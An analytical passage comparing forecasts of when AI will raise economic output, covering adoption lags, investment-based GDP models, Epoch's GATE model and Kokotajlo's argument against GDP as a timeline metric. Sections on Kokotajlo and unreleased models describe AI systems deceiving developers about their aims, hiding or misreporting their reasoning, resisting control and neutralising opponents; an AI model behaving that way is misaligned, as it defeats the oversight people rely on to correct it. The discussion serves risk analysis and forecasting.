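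Radiology shows how hard it can be to tell whether AI lacks an ability or employers are slow to adopt it. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades, and Narayanan knows of no particular missing ability that explains this growth. Patel could reply that radiologists do more than read scans, and that AI cannot yet do the whole job.

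His argument from revenue is easier to check, and revenue figures from 2026 weaken part of it. In December 2025 Patel put AI companies' revenue four orders of magnitude below knowledge workers' wages, or one ten-thousandth of them. The gap was already smaller. According to You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $30 billion a year at the start of 2026, which is a thousandth of knowledge workers' wages if those wages total $30 trillion. By August the two companies' combined revenue had reached an annual rate of $105 billion.

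Patel expected AI revenue to reach the hundreds of billions by 2030, after significant progress on continual learning. You and Bye cite an estimate that the generative AI market was already approaching $200 billion a year in the summer of 2026, when Patel still described continual learning as a future development. A lot of revenue evidently does not depend on continual learning. His claim that AI companies will not earn trillions without it has not yet been tested.

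The timing of the growth does fit his view that abilities matter most. You and Bye suggest that coding agents, which write and test software largely on their own, crossed a critical threshold around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Revenue growth then accelerated, though large firms' purchasing rules presumably had not changed that winter. Abilities kept improving faster than some forecasters expected. One recalls in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that by early March her January forecast for software tasks already looked clearly too cautious.

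### Fast but not instant adoption

Patel put his "cope" argument to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei agreed that AI cannot yet do everything people can, but he also described delays unrelated to its abilities.

His main example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which a single developer can start using straight away. In a large company, lawyers have to review it, security staff have to approve it and someone has to set up access. Senior managers who do not follow AI closely have to be convinced that it is worth, say, $50 million, and then explain to those below them how 3,000 developers will start using it. Start-ups therefore adopt the tool many months before a large food company does, although both get the same model. Some big firms want it so much that they skip part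 of their usual process.

Amodei thinks AI models are improving rapidly and that their spread through the economy is also rapid but lags slightly behind. He thinks AI is spreading much faster than any earlier technology. As evidence, he cites Anthropic's revenue, which grew from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025.

Anthropic's growth overstates the speed of adoption because the company was also catching up with a larger rival. According to You and Bye, the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI roughly tripled in 2024 and grew 4.7-fold in 2025, which is still exceptionally fast for companies of their size. Amodei guessed that Anthropic's growth would slow somewhat in 2026, but its annualized revenue had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July.

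User numbers are more open to dispute than revenue. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* counts AI among the fastest-adopted technologies in history and notes that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these were mostly curious early users, and that ChatGPT apparently had only 200 million a year later. Companies rarely pay billions out of curiosity, but AI revenue doesn't show how much more they produce. It is also still only about a thousandth of the world economy, so even record growth could have little effect on measured output.

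Amodei and Patel disagree most about learning on the job. Patel suggested that programming is a special case because the code serves as a memory. Amodei replied that a programmer may need six months to learn a large program, whereas a model can read the code and start work. But Patel's video editors spend months learning what he and his audience like, and he sees nothing comparable to code that records such knowledge in most other jobs. Amodei thought a model could learn these preferences from past interviews, the history of edits and questions to the staff, once it was good enough at using a computer.

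In the interview, Amodei estimated that coding models sped up Anthropic's work by only 15 to 20 percent overall, even though its staff do not have to wait for a purchasing department to approve Claude and some of its engineers no longer write any code. If he is right, gains were modest even with almost no adoption lag, which suggests that missing abilities or bottlenecks of the kind Cowen describes held them back. But six months earlier, Amodei would have put the figure at about 5 percent. Such a quick rise is hard to explain if better models cannot get around the bottlenecks.

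### Three economic timelines

Suppose a company releases a model tomorrow that can do any office job as well as an experienced employee. Narayanan and Kapoor would still expect the economic effects to take decades, and Cowen would expect growth to stay close to 2.5 percent. Patel would expect firms to adopt the model faster than they hire people, causing output to rise suddenly. Amodei thinks AI companies could take one to five years to earn trillions of dollars, though he doubts it would take five.

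They also disagree about when that will happen. In February 2026, Amodei's hunch was that it would take one to three years. In December 2025, Patel thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. Until then, Patel's economic timeline looks much like Cowen's, so a few more years of modest growth would not show whether he or Cowen is right.

A halt in model improvement would help show which explanation is right. Output should keep rising for many years as firms learn to use what they have if slow adoption is the main problem, but the gains should level off much sooner if missing abilities are. In a 2025 post for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel rejected the idea that, even if all progress stopped, today's systems would change the economy far more than the internet did. Nobody is likely to run this experiment, and firms switch to a new model before anyone can see how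 much they would eventually have gained from the old one.

Comparing new firms with old ones is more practical. A start-up has no old routines to change and hardly any approval process. If slow adoption is holding output back, start-ups built around AI should produce far more per worker than established competitors and take customers from them. If they do only slightly better, the models are probably not good enough yet. Patel raised a similar point in the interview when he asked where all the new software is if coding tools help so much. Amodei answered mainly from his experience at Anthropic.

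The arrival of continual learning would be another test, but the result could be hard to interpret. Patel expects it to come in small steps that competitors soon copy, so even if he is right, output could rise over several years and look much like Amodei's steep climb. Comparing when start-ups and large companies benefit would then be more informative than the national total. If large companies gain almost as soon as start-ups do after each new model, missing abilities were the main obstacle, but if they gain years later from the same model, the main obstacle was slow adoption.

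## The view that investment signals a growth surge within years

Companies have to decide how much to spend on data centres before anyone knows what AI will add to output. If they decide sensibly, their spending shows what they expect to earn. Wachter and Wachter use this idea to estimate that AI will add between 5 and 58 percent to US GDP by 2030, on top of normal growth.

Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks progress in AI, made assumptions about how much work computing power can automate, then calculated how much the world should invest. In the default run of their model, *GATE* (2025), the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027.

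Neither model includes years of reorganisation or slow adoption, so output follows investment quickly in both.

### Working backwards from capital expenditure

Wachter and Wachter divide the economy into an AI sector, represented by the five big technology companies, and everything else. Each sector's output is

Y = z^(2/3) × K^(1/3)

K is the sector's capital, and z is its productivity, which here also covers labour. The exponent 1/3 is capital's share of income. In the AI sector z normally stays constant, but in rare years it jumps by a large factor.

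A company gains from adding capital as long as the last dollar earns enough to cover depreciation and the return investors require. For the AI sector, Wachter and Wachter put depreciation at 25 percent a year and the required return at 15 percent, so $100 of computers has to earn $40 a year. Each further dollar of capital earns less than the one before, unless productivity rises. With this production function, the best amount of capital is proportional to z, so if z doubles, companies want twice as much capital, whatever return investors require.

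The size of the jump can therefore be worked out from spending. The five companies invested $155 billion in 2022, which would just maintain a stock of $620 billion if a quarter of it wore out each year. Wachter and Wachter expect them to invest $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027. In that time the companies have to replace a quarter of the old stock, expand it by a factor J, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the three remaining years:

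2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + (J − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × J)

J comes to about 2.7. With a smaller jump in productivity, the companies would lose money on part of what they are building.

The result depends heavily on spending in 2027, for which none of the five companies has published formal guidance. Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for that year, 44 percent of the total, from contracts, leases and similar evidence. If spending in 2027 only matched the $755 billion forecast for 2026, J would be about 2.4. The result also depends on depreciation. Data-centre buildings last much longer than chips, and if AI capital as a whole loses only 15 percent of its value a year, J falls to 2.2. Under either assumption, the companies still seem to expect a great deal from AI.

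The timing of the spending fits less well. If productivity had jumped once before 2024, as the calculation assumes, companies free to adjust immediately would have spent about $1.2 trillion in 2024 and roughly $420 billion in each later year. They spent $226 billion in 2024 and have spent more every year since. Shortages of chips and electricity could explain the slow start, but so could expectations that rose gradually. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the usual way of modelling adjustment costs does not help explain this pattern, because it makes investment slow down over time.

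Output in Wachter and Wachter's model rises in two steps. When productivity jumps, the AI sector's output rises by 93 percent with its existing capital. Once companies have built the additional capital, output reaches 2.7 times its original level. The first step alone would have raised US GDP by almost 3 percent, far more than the half a point that Furman estimates AI has added to productivity so far. The comparison is a little unfair, because Wachter and Wachter deliberately compress several years into one moment. But they agree that the boom is "in investment data, but not yet in productivity data".

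### One jump or three

The investment figures support only one jump. For the years after 2027, Wachter and Wachter assume a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, explained this choice in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth, and the Economics* (2026), saying that nobody knows what will happen and that a coin flip is the most uncertain event there is.

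| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | GDP added by 2030 | AI share of output | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5.4% | 8.0% | $441 billion |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19.7% | 19.0% | $1,186 billion |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58.2% | 38.7% | $3,192 billion |

In the model, the AI sector starts at about 3 percent of US output. One jump raises it to about 8 percent of the original GDP, which adds 5 percent to the total. A second jump raises the sector to 22 percent and a third to 60 percent. The paper's introduction gives about 40 percent for the top scenario, but its abstract and results give 58 percent, which roughly matches this arithmetic.

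The probability-weighted average of the scenarios is a 26 percent gain in GDP, and about four fifths of that comes from further jumps that are each given a 50 percent chance. If each further jump had a 10 percent chance instead, the same investment data would give an average gain of about 8 percent. The top scenario, with three jumps, also depends on the size of each jump. It adds about 39 percent if AI capital lasts longer and J is 2.2.

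Even the moderate scenario is high by some economists' standards. Wachter and Wachter contrast it with Daron Acemoglu's estimate, based on which tasks AI can do, that AI would raise TFP by about 0.7 percent over ten years. They call their own 5-point figure an order of magnitude larger, but it measures GDP, and part of it comes from companies owning more computers. Only about 3 of those points would count as TFP, which is still roughly four times Acemoglu's estimate.

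Jessica Wachter told The Capitol Forum that the moderate scenario's yearly effect is similar to that of the 1990s information technology boom. She considers the scenario pessimistic because it assumes that AI gets no better than current investment already implies. Yearly investment in that scenario also falls to less than half of the 2027 estimate. That drop would reduce measured growth while it lasted, although lower equipment imports would offset much of the effect.

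Some AI executives expect far more. Amodei has described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Wachter and Wachter interpret as 300 million additional workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or $52 trillion in total. That would take about three further jumps, one more than their top scenario includes.

For the years after 2030, Wachter and Wachter use share prices to estimate the chance of a jump. Dividends on the main US share index are about 1 percent of its price, so if investors require a return of 8 percent, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7 percent a year. Wachter and Wachter assume the AI sector grows at this rate, which implies a 4 percent chance of a jump each year. This inference is looser than the one from investment because the index covers many companies that have little to do with AI. With these odds, the moderate scenario adds 30 percent to GDP by 2050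 on average, but in 44 percent of simulations no jump occurs after 2030.

### How investment pays for more investment in GATE

*GATE* describes the whole world economy, and a single imaginary planner makes every decision in it. Each year the planner divides output among five uses:

output = consumption + computers + hardware research + software research + other capital

The planner tries to maximize people's consumption over the long run, giving less weight to later consumption. The second, third and fourth uses increase the world's effective computing power, which is the number of operations its computers can perform, adjusted for software efficiency. Better software improves every existing computer at once, whereas better hardware improves only new ones.

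Computing power has two uses. Training makes models more capable, and so increases the share of tasks AI can do. That share starts at 10 percent and reaches 100 percent when training has used about 10^36.5 operations, some 60 billion times as many as the largest training run at the start of 2025. The rest of the computing power runs the trained models. The Epoch AI researchers count this work in "digital workers":

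digital workers on a task = computing power assigned to the task / computing power needed to match one person

Digital workers raise output, and the planner can spend some of the extra output on more computing power. The number of workers in GATE can grow as fast as people build computers and improve software, while in most growth models it grows only with the population.

In GATE, tasks that only people can do still hold output back, but less than in Cowen's bottleneck argument, because plenty of one kind of work partly makes up for a shortage of another. Cowen's formula allows a gain of at most a factor of 1.5 when AI takes over a third of the work. At GATE's default setting, unlimited AI labour in a third of all tasks would raise the economy's combined labour input by a factor of about 1.9, even if no worker changed jobs. The gain would be larger if displaced workers moved to the remaining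 tasks.

This is why growth in GATE accelerates sharply long before AI can do every task. Potlogea and Ho (2025) write in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks. They define explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year, which requires AI to be able to do roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

### Where GATE delays consumption and output

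In the default run, the planner puts 24 percent of world output into AI in 2025, or about $25 trillion. Potlogea and Ho explain that the world's workers earn around $50 trillion a year, so it pays to spend enormous sums to bring full automation forward. People would have much less to consume in the meantime, but measured output includes the investment, so official figures could show a boom before households benefited from it.

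Training causes a different delay, because a computer training next year's model cannot do other work. A model only has to be trained once, since developers can copy it as often as they like, but running it takes computing power every time. The planner can also use a model for tasks beyond its training by running it for longer. At the default setting, however, a model with a tenth of the training a task calls for needs 100 times the usual computing power to do it.

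This may displace little current work at first, because GATE starts with about 200 times as much computing power for running models each year as the largest training run had used in total. It displaces more if the planner chooses much larger training runs. Computing time spent on training adds nothing to current output in GATE, but GDP counts some of it as research, so part of this delay would not appear in measured output.

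Rapid expansion is also expensive, because chip factories take about two years to build and rely on specialised suppliers. For a year in which the stock of computers receives additions equal to a share x of its size, the default cost is

cost = value of the existing stock × ((1 + 2x)^4 − 1) / 8

New computers cost their normal price when the planner adds very few relative to the existing stock. They cost almost four times as much when the planner adds half as many as already exist, and ten times as much when it adds as many as already exist. About 30 percent of computers wear out each year, so the planner pays more than double the normal price just to keep the stock constant. Other capital has milder adjustment costs.

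These costs slow the feedback loop, but they are evidently too low to prevent very fast growth. The rewards of automation are so large that the planner pays the costs.

### The forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027

In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), a podcast episode about GATE, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin singled out the growth figure for 2027, and both put the chance of growth that fast at around one in a thousand. Benzell said that workers everywhere, including people who mine by hand or clean houses, would on average have to become far more productive within two years. Even if AI could take over all work that people can do remotely, which he put at a quarter of all work, he could not see how output would rise that much so soon. By December 2026, no official US figure pointed to growth of this kind.

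They also tried to get slower growth from the model. One setting determines how far training must scale up before AI begins to take over new tasks. When Fradkin raised that threshold, the surge came in 2028 instead of 2027. Benzell entered the most pessimistic values that Epoch AI's website allowed and still got world growth of 10 percent in 2030. He objected that a useful model should be able to produce a future without a surge.

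GATE's own researchers do not defend the 2027 figure. Potlogea and Ho call growth of 23 percent that year extremely unlikely. Epoch AI's guide to the model describes the results as conditional forecasts that depend on the assumptions a user enters, and warns that the numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns.

They tested three changes that should restrain growth. In the first, AI developers capture only a small part of the value of their research and invest less in it. In the second, investors are unsure how far automation can go, with a 50 percent chance that it never gets beyond 30 percent of tasks. In the third, workers can't move to new tasks when AI takes over their old ones. With all three in place, the world economy grows by 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak. Growth still becomes explosive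 near full automation.

Potlogea and Ho conclude that a growth surge needs less automation than they had thought. They think it is unjustified to be very confident either that explosive growth will come this century or that it cannot.

Their tests leave out the obstacles that matter most for the next few years. GATE treats a task as open to AI as soon as a model can do it, so it has no adoption lag of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Firms in GATE also do not have to retrain staff or redesign work. Fradkin suggested that many organisations may already be making these investments, which go unrecorded, with the gains to follow in five or ten years. GATE also does not distinguish robots from other machines, although automating every physical job would mean replacing much of the world's equipment.

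Some of GATE's other omissions lower its growth forecasts. In the model, AI produces no inventions outside computing, and total factor productivity (TFP) stays constant. Over decades, these omissions could matter more than the missing delays, but they don't make the forecast for 2027 more credible.

The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, admired its handling of computing power and recommended publication. His main worry was that the model treats as fixed how much AI and human work complement each other. An AI that does routine tasks for experienced staff makes them more valuable, but a better one might supervise or replace them. He thought letting this relationship change could significantly alter the predictions.

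Golub also asked for a clearer account of the tradeoff between training and running models. In GATE, more training makes difficult tasks cheaper to run, but in practice the largest models usually cost the most per piece of text they process. A large model can still be cheaper per task if it needs fewer attempts. If it does not, the planner gains less than GATE assumes by giving up current use for training.

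### What companies' spending can reveal

The two models conflict on how much to trust investors. The five technology companies' investment in 2025 was less than a sixtieth of what GATE's planner would have spent on AI that year. When Potlogea and Ho added weaker research incentives and uncertain investors, modeled AI investment still came to about 15 percent of world output. If companies are as well informed as Wachter and Wachter assume, they apparently expect much lower returns than GATE predicts. Their spending is a poor guide to future output if GATE is right, because they are then badly misjudging AI.

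Potlogea and Ho cannot fully explain the gap. They suggest that investors may fear regulation or heavy taxes, doubt that robots will become cheap, or simply follow convention. They also acknowledge that investors may see flaws in the model. Even so, they take the results as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. The gap is at least as good a reason to doubt GATE, whose default run had already been wrong about investment in 2025, its most immediate testable prediction.

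Wachter and Wachter consider the possibility that companies are wrong. Managers can all be too optimistic at once, as they were in the 1990s, when telephone companies laid far too much fibre-optic cable. If customers turn out not to want much more AI, companies will cut investment and the extra growth will shrink or disappear. The calculation shows what managers believe, so it would produce the same result in a bubble.

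Competition can also lead to overbuilding even when every company judges the technology correctly. Suppose five companies each see a one in five chance of winning a market worth $100 billion. Each might reasonably spend up to $20 billion to compete, so their combined spending could equal the market's entire value. An observer who inferred productivity from that $100 billion would overestimate future output, because most of the investment duplicates what rivals are building.

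In response, Wachter and Wachter repeated their calculation for each company, assuming that company expected to be the only survivor. The implied jumps range from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. This confirms that every company expects to gain a lot, but their expectations could still conflict, since Oracle may be counting on customers that Microsoft also expects to win.

Other pressures lead companies to invest too little. They cannot charge for all the benefits of their research, and cautious managers may hesitate to invest in something so new. In the podcast, Fradkin guessed that these pressures outweigh the race to build. Nobody has measured either one for AI, so the factor of 2.7 could be too high or too low.

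Another problem is that Wachter and Wachter hold the output of all other sectors constant and add the AI sector's growth on top. The AI that businesses buy is an intermediate input, so the model implies that they quickly use it to produce additional output worth at least as much as they paid. Slow adoption and reorganisation would delay that output. If customers gain more than they pay, however, GDP would rise more than the model predicts, which is why Jessica Wachter told The Capitol Forum that her figures are an underestimate.

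The calculation also assumes that wages and financing adjust without friction, that investors worldwide supply as much capital as the AI sector wants at a fixed return, and that no other sector shrinks as a result. But data-centre builders compete with other firms for electricians, equipment and loans. Some of the AI sector's growth would then come at the expense of other output, and even an accurate estimate of the sector's productivity would overstate the gain in GDP.

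Jessica Wachter believes that the productivity growth is real, but she is less sure when it will come. She said it might come by 2028 or not until 2034. The difference matters to the companies because, at the depreciation rate in her model, equipment bought in 2026 will have lost 90 percent of its value by 2034. Managers could lose most of the money they are spending now even if they are right about what AI will eventually do.

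## The view that economic output is the wrong measure for AI timelines

Investors care when AI raises output because they have to earn their money back, but that date may come too late to be useful to people who worry about losing control of AI. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that people could lose most of their ability to reduce AI risk years before growth in world output rises from about 3 percent a year to something like 9 percent or more. He calls this loss the point of no return, though he thinks it is more likely to be gradual than to happen in a single day.

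He objects to forecasters using GDP growth to judge how close dangerous AI is. He does not claim that AI will raise output late or only a little, and anyone who wants to know when GDP will surge still has to forecast GDP.

### Two effects of the same progress

Kokotajlo starts from the premise that only AI is likely to push growth that high within about twenty years. He considers fusion power, space mining and 3D printing and thinks none of them could do it. Faster growth would therefore come some time after AI gains the necessary abilities. A loss of control would also follow from AI's abilities, again after some delay:

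date of faster growth = date of abilities that raise growth + time to deploy them

point of no return = date of abilities that threaten control + time they take to have that effect

Nobody has shown that the abilities AI needs to transform the economy will arrive at the same time as those it needs to cause a disaster, or that both will take equally long to have their effects. Suppose AI can do enough work to transform the economy in 2028, but firms need six years to deploy it, so growth speeds up in 2034. If the more dangerous abilities arrive in 2031 and take one year to cause a disaster, the point of no return comes in 2032, two years before growth speeds up, even though the useful abilities came first.

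The current boom in data-centre spending slightly complicates the first premise, because it raises GDP before anyone has trained the models that the data centres will run. But the spending is far too small to lift world growth to 9 percent.

Kokotajlo gives several reasons why people could lose control quickly. AI has to be cheaper than people to automate jobs across the economy, but a single system could secretly guide a political faction even if it cost a million dollars a day. Faster economic growth requires new products and factories, and established firms obstruct it. Conquest can be faster than growth, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI with harmful aims might not need to conquer anything if it could persuade the authorities to keep ignoring the few people who want stronger safeguards.

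In one scenario, firms take several years to deploy new technology widely enough to affect world output. Weaker AI systems are already very profitable and their failures have alarmed everyone, so people have plenty of warning, but none of it comes from GDP. Developers then build a more capable system that deceives them about its aims, and it neutralises its opponents long before firms have finished deploying the older technology. Research speeds up so much that growth later jumps from 3 percent a year to 300 percent.

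Kokotajlo also imagines persuasion tools that ruin public debate, and rival powers that keep their best AI for themselves. He argues that with so many possibilities, at least one is likely to happen before growth speeds up. This follows only if some of them are reasonably probable, and most require AI, or people using it, to outmanoeuvre governments. He describes the essay as a strong opinion, lightly held, and accepts that the point of no return could also come years after growth speeds up.

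In a comment on the essay, Matthew Barnett cited the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who write that a general-purpose technology may at first reduce output because adjusting to it is costly. Kokotajlo called this an excellent point. It would make growth an even less reliable warning, since output could fall while AI was advancing.

### European conquest before industrial growth

Kokotajlo draws a historical comparison with European empires. By 1700 they ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. He thinks people elsewhere could by then do little to stop European dominance. Yet world output still seemed to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and growth did not really pick up until around 1850.

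When Kokotajlo posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader replied that European growth was already extraordinary by the period in question. The reader used Britain's population as a rough guide to output. It grew by 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 1500, which was fast for the time, and by 0.39 percent a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the leading countries is a better measure than world output, and that the comparison supported him less than he had thought.

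In the same figures, Spain supports Kokotajlo's view. It conquered much of the Americas, but its population grew by only 0.13 percent a year between 1500 and 1700, hardly faster than the 0.11 percent of the previous five centuries. Someone watching these figures might have noticed a change in Britain, but probably not in Spain. As Kokotajlo himself warns, though, one episode is thin evidence about AI.

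### Definitions based on growth

Many forecasters define their terms by economic growth. In AI forecasting, a takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects a slow takeoff, meaning that world output doubles over a full four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year. He reasons that before anyone builds very powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse version, which would raise growth almost as much.

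Under another common definition, from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, AI is transformative if it would make the world economy grow ten times as fast, assuming people used it everywhere it was profitable. Because of that assumption, the definition doesn't depend on how quickly people adopt AI. Transformative AI could exist for years while growth stayed at 3 percent, so Kokotajlo's argument is weaker against this definition than against Christiano's. The definition still doesn't address whether the abilities that raise growth are the dangerous ones.

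Kokotajlo also rejects the common inference that, because AI isn't yet adding noticeably to growth, very powerful AI must be at least five years away. If deployment takes several years, today's growth mostly reflects what AI could do several years ago.

Historical data give Christiano's view some support. The research group AI Impacts looked for cases in which world output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found such cases only before 3000 BC, and estimates of output that far back are extremely uncertain.

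But *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI could improve steadily and still produce a sudden jump in GDP, because it might remain a tiny part of the economy until shortly before it dominates. A reply to that post on LessWrong assumes AI can replace people perfectly, so total output is the sum of what AI and people produce. The outcome then depends on whether AI output grows more or less than about threefold each year. The table shows this for an economy where human output grows 3 percent a year.

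| Yearly growth factor of AI output | AI output relative to human output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth in total output over the previous four years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 119% |
| 5 | 32% | 49% |
| 10 | 12% | 26% |

Only the first case is a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition. In the last case, AI output is still about 1 percent of human output a year before the doubling begins. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew at nearly the middle row's pace in 2025, but revenue is not output, and the companies would have to sustain that pace for several more years. The calculation also ignores bottlenecks by assuming that people never slow AI down.

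### Christiano's reply

Christiano was not persuaded when the two discussed the essay. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano replied that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so companies could deploy a system and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better version exists. Growth would therefore come before the point of no return. Kokotajlo found the examples helpful but did not change his mind.

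The evidence since then partly supports each of them. Companies can sell access to a new model on the day they release it. But large firms are still slow to approve AI tools, and a faster product cycle at an AI company does not shorten the time it takes to build a factory. Christiano is also less certain than his definition may suggest. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

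If Christiano is right, world growth should climb well above 10 percent while people can still change course, and governments would get some warning from official statistics. Growth could instead be close to normal when AI systems already do most AI research, as Kokotajlo argues, in which case the warnings would come from laboratory tests and security incidents. Modest growth in 2026 is compatible with both views.

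Some economists now expect the gap Kokotajlo described between AI capabilities and economic growth, though they don't share his focus on risk. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) write that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but that growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable expectation for advanced economies. If they are right, anyone who treats 9 percent growth as the sign of powerful AI could be waiting until well into the 2030s.

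### Models that companies keep to themselves

Most delays between a model's ability and its economic output begin when customers get access to it. Developers can add an earlier delay by not releasing the model. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a November Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills reports that many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. In internal tests, the models have been difficult or even impossible to control, and some have hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it.

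Staff at AI companies are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. These choices would affect forecasts differently. If companies stopped training, they would delay both new abilities and the economic output that depends on them. If they kept new models internal, the abilities would arrive on schedule, but other firms could not use them. The companies might also use the models to speed up their own research, which would bring later abilities forward while the rest of the economy still lacked access.

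Little of this would show up in GDP. National accounts record a company's own research roughly at cost, so a model that made its researchers ten times as effective would add little to measured output until the company sold something as a result. GDP also doesn't record that an unreleased version of Claude has already produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that had been open for more than 150 years.

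OpenAI told Mills that it has adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of models. It said it may slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. Anthropic's answer fits Kokotajlo's argument, because a model that nobody outside the company can use could still be dangerous.

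Nobody can yet say how much output these decisions will delay. The employees spoke anonymously, and some fear that executives will put profits first. If they do, the models may reach customers fairly soon. Companies could also sell products built on a model, such as tools for scientific work, without giving outsiders full access to the model itself. Output would then rise in a few fields first.

### Other indicators

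Kokotajlo has said that share prices of AI companies are a significantly better guide than world GDP, though still not a great one. Prices move as soon as investors change their minds, but they depend on both the size and the timing of expected profits, so a high price does not show when output will rise.

Revenue is closer to the economic timeline because it shows that customers are using AI and consider it worth paying for. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimate that the leading AI developer's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in an index of AI capabilities. They caution that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to customers instead of research. Revenue doesn't measure how much more customers produce, and it would understate AI's abilities if developers kept their best models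 internal.

Task length, the METR measure introduced earlier, reflects ability more and the economy less. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) called it the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate programming. But most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes, so the measure becomes less reliable as models improve. It also varies with the kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that models can handle software tasks about 20 times as long when the results are easy to check. Much ordinary office work is hard to check, so models may handle long software tasks well before they can handle similarly long tasks in other fields.

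By August, Lifland and colleagues preferred to ask how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo put the speedup at a factor of 2 and assumed that the gain above 1 doubles every five months. He set the threshold at a factor of 20, roughly where a leading company would sooner lose its human programmers than its AI. The time remaining is

5 months × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

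That gives a date of May 2028. The starting point is uncertain because Anthropic's staff reported a 4x speedup, while a METR study found 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR considered too low. Even if the date is correct, it is a timeline for AI capability in one occupation, at companies with unusually little resistance to AI.

Research speed has moved forecasts more than any other indicator. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and found its models improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders cannot fully check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative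 in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, five days after METR published its report, which was their largest single reason for the change. All of them now think AI that can replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Cotra defines transformative AI by economic growth, but she also reasons from research speed in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). She concludes that Anthropic has probably crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.

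None of these forecasts gives a date for higher output. If firms need three years to put a model to wide use, by then developers working at the old pace would be three years of progress ahead of what most firms were using. At twice that pace, they would be ahead by what used to be six years of progress. Faster research could bring higher output sooner and still leave GDP further behind what AI can do.

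## Whether output lagged behind investment in electricity and computing

Economists who expect AI to raise output after a delay usually point to two earlier technologies. American factories began using electric motors in the 1880s, but their productivity did not surge until the 1920s. Businesses had been buying computers for decades when US productivity growth picked up in about 1995. The economic historian Paul David, in *Computer and Dynamo*, compared the two cases to explain why computers had so far done little for productivity. (A dynamo is an electric generator.)

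National figures show that output lagged behind investment in both electricity and computing. But some causes of these delays, such as the lack of cheap power in much of the country, have no close equivalent for firms that want to use AI. How far the history applies to AI therefore depends on which causes mattered most.

### From one engine to a motor for every machine

In a typical factory of the early 1880s, one steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. It turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling on each floor, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. The system ran all day, even when few machines were in use.

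*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how manufacturers at first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. In the 1890s some began to use group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for a few machines, so one workshop could stop while the others kept running. Under unit drive, every machine had its own motor and the shafts disappeared. A few manufacturers tried this before 1900, but group drive remained common until after the First World War.

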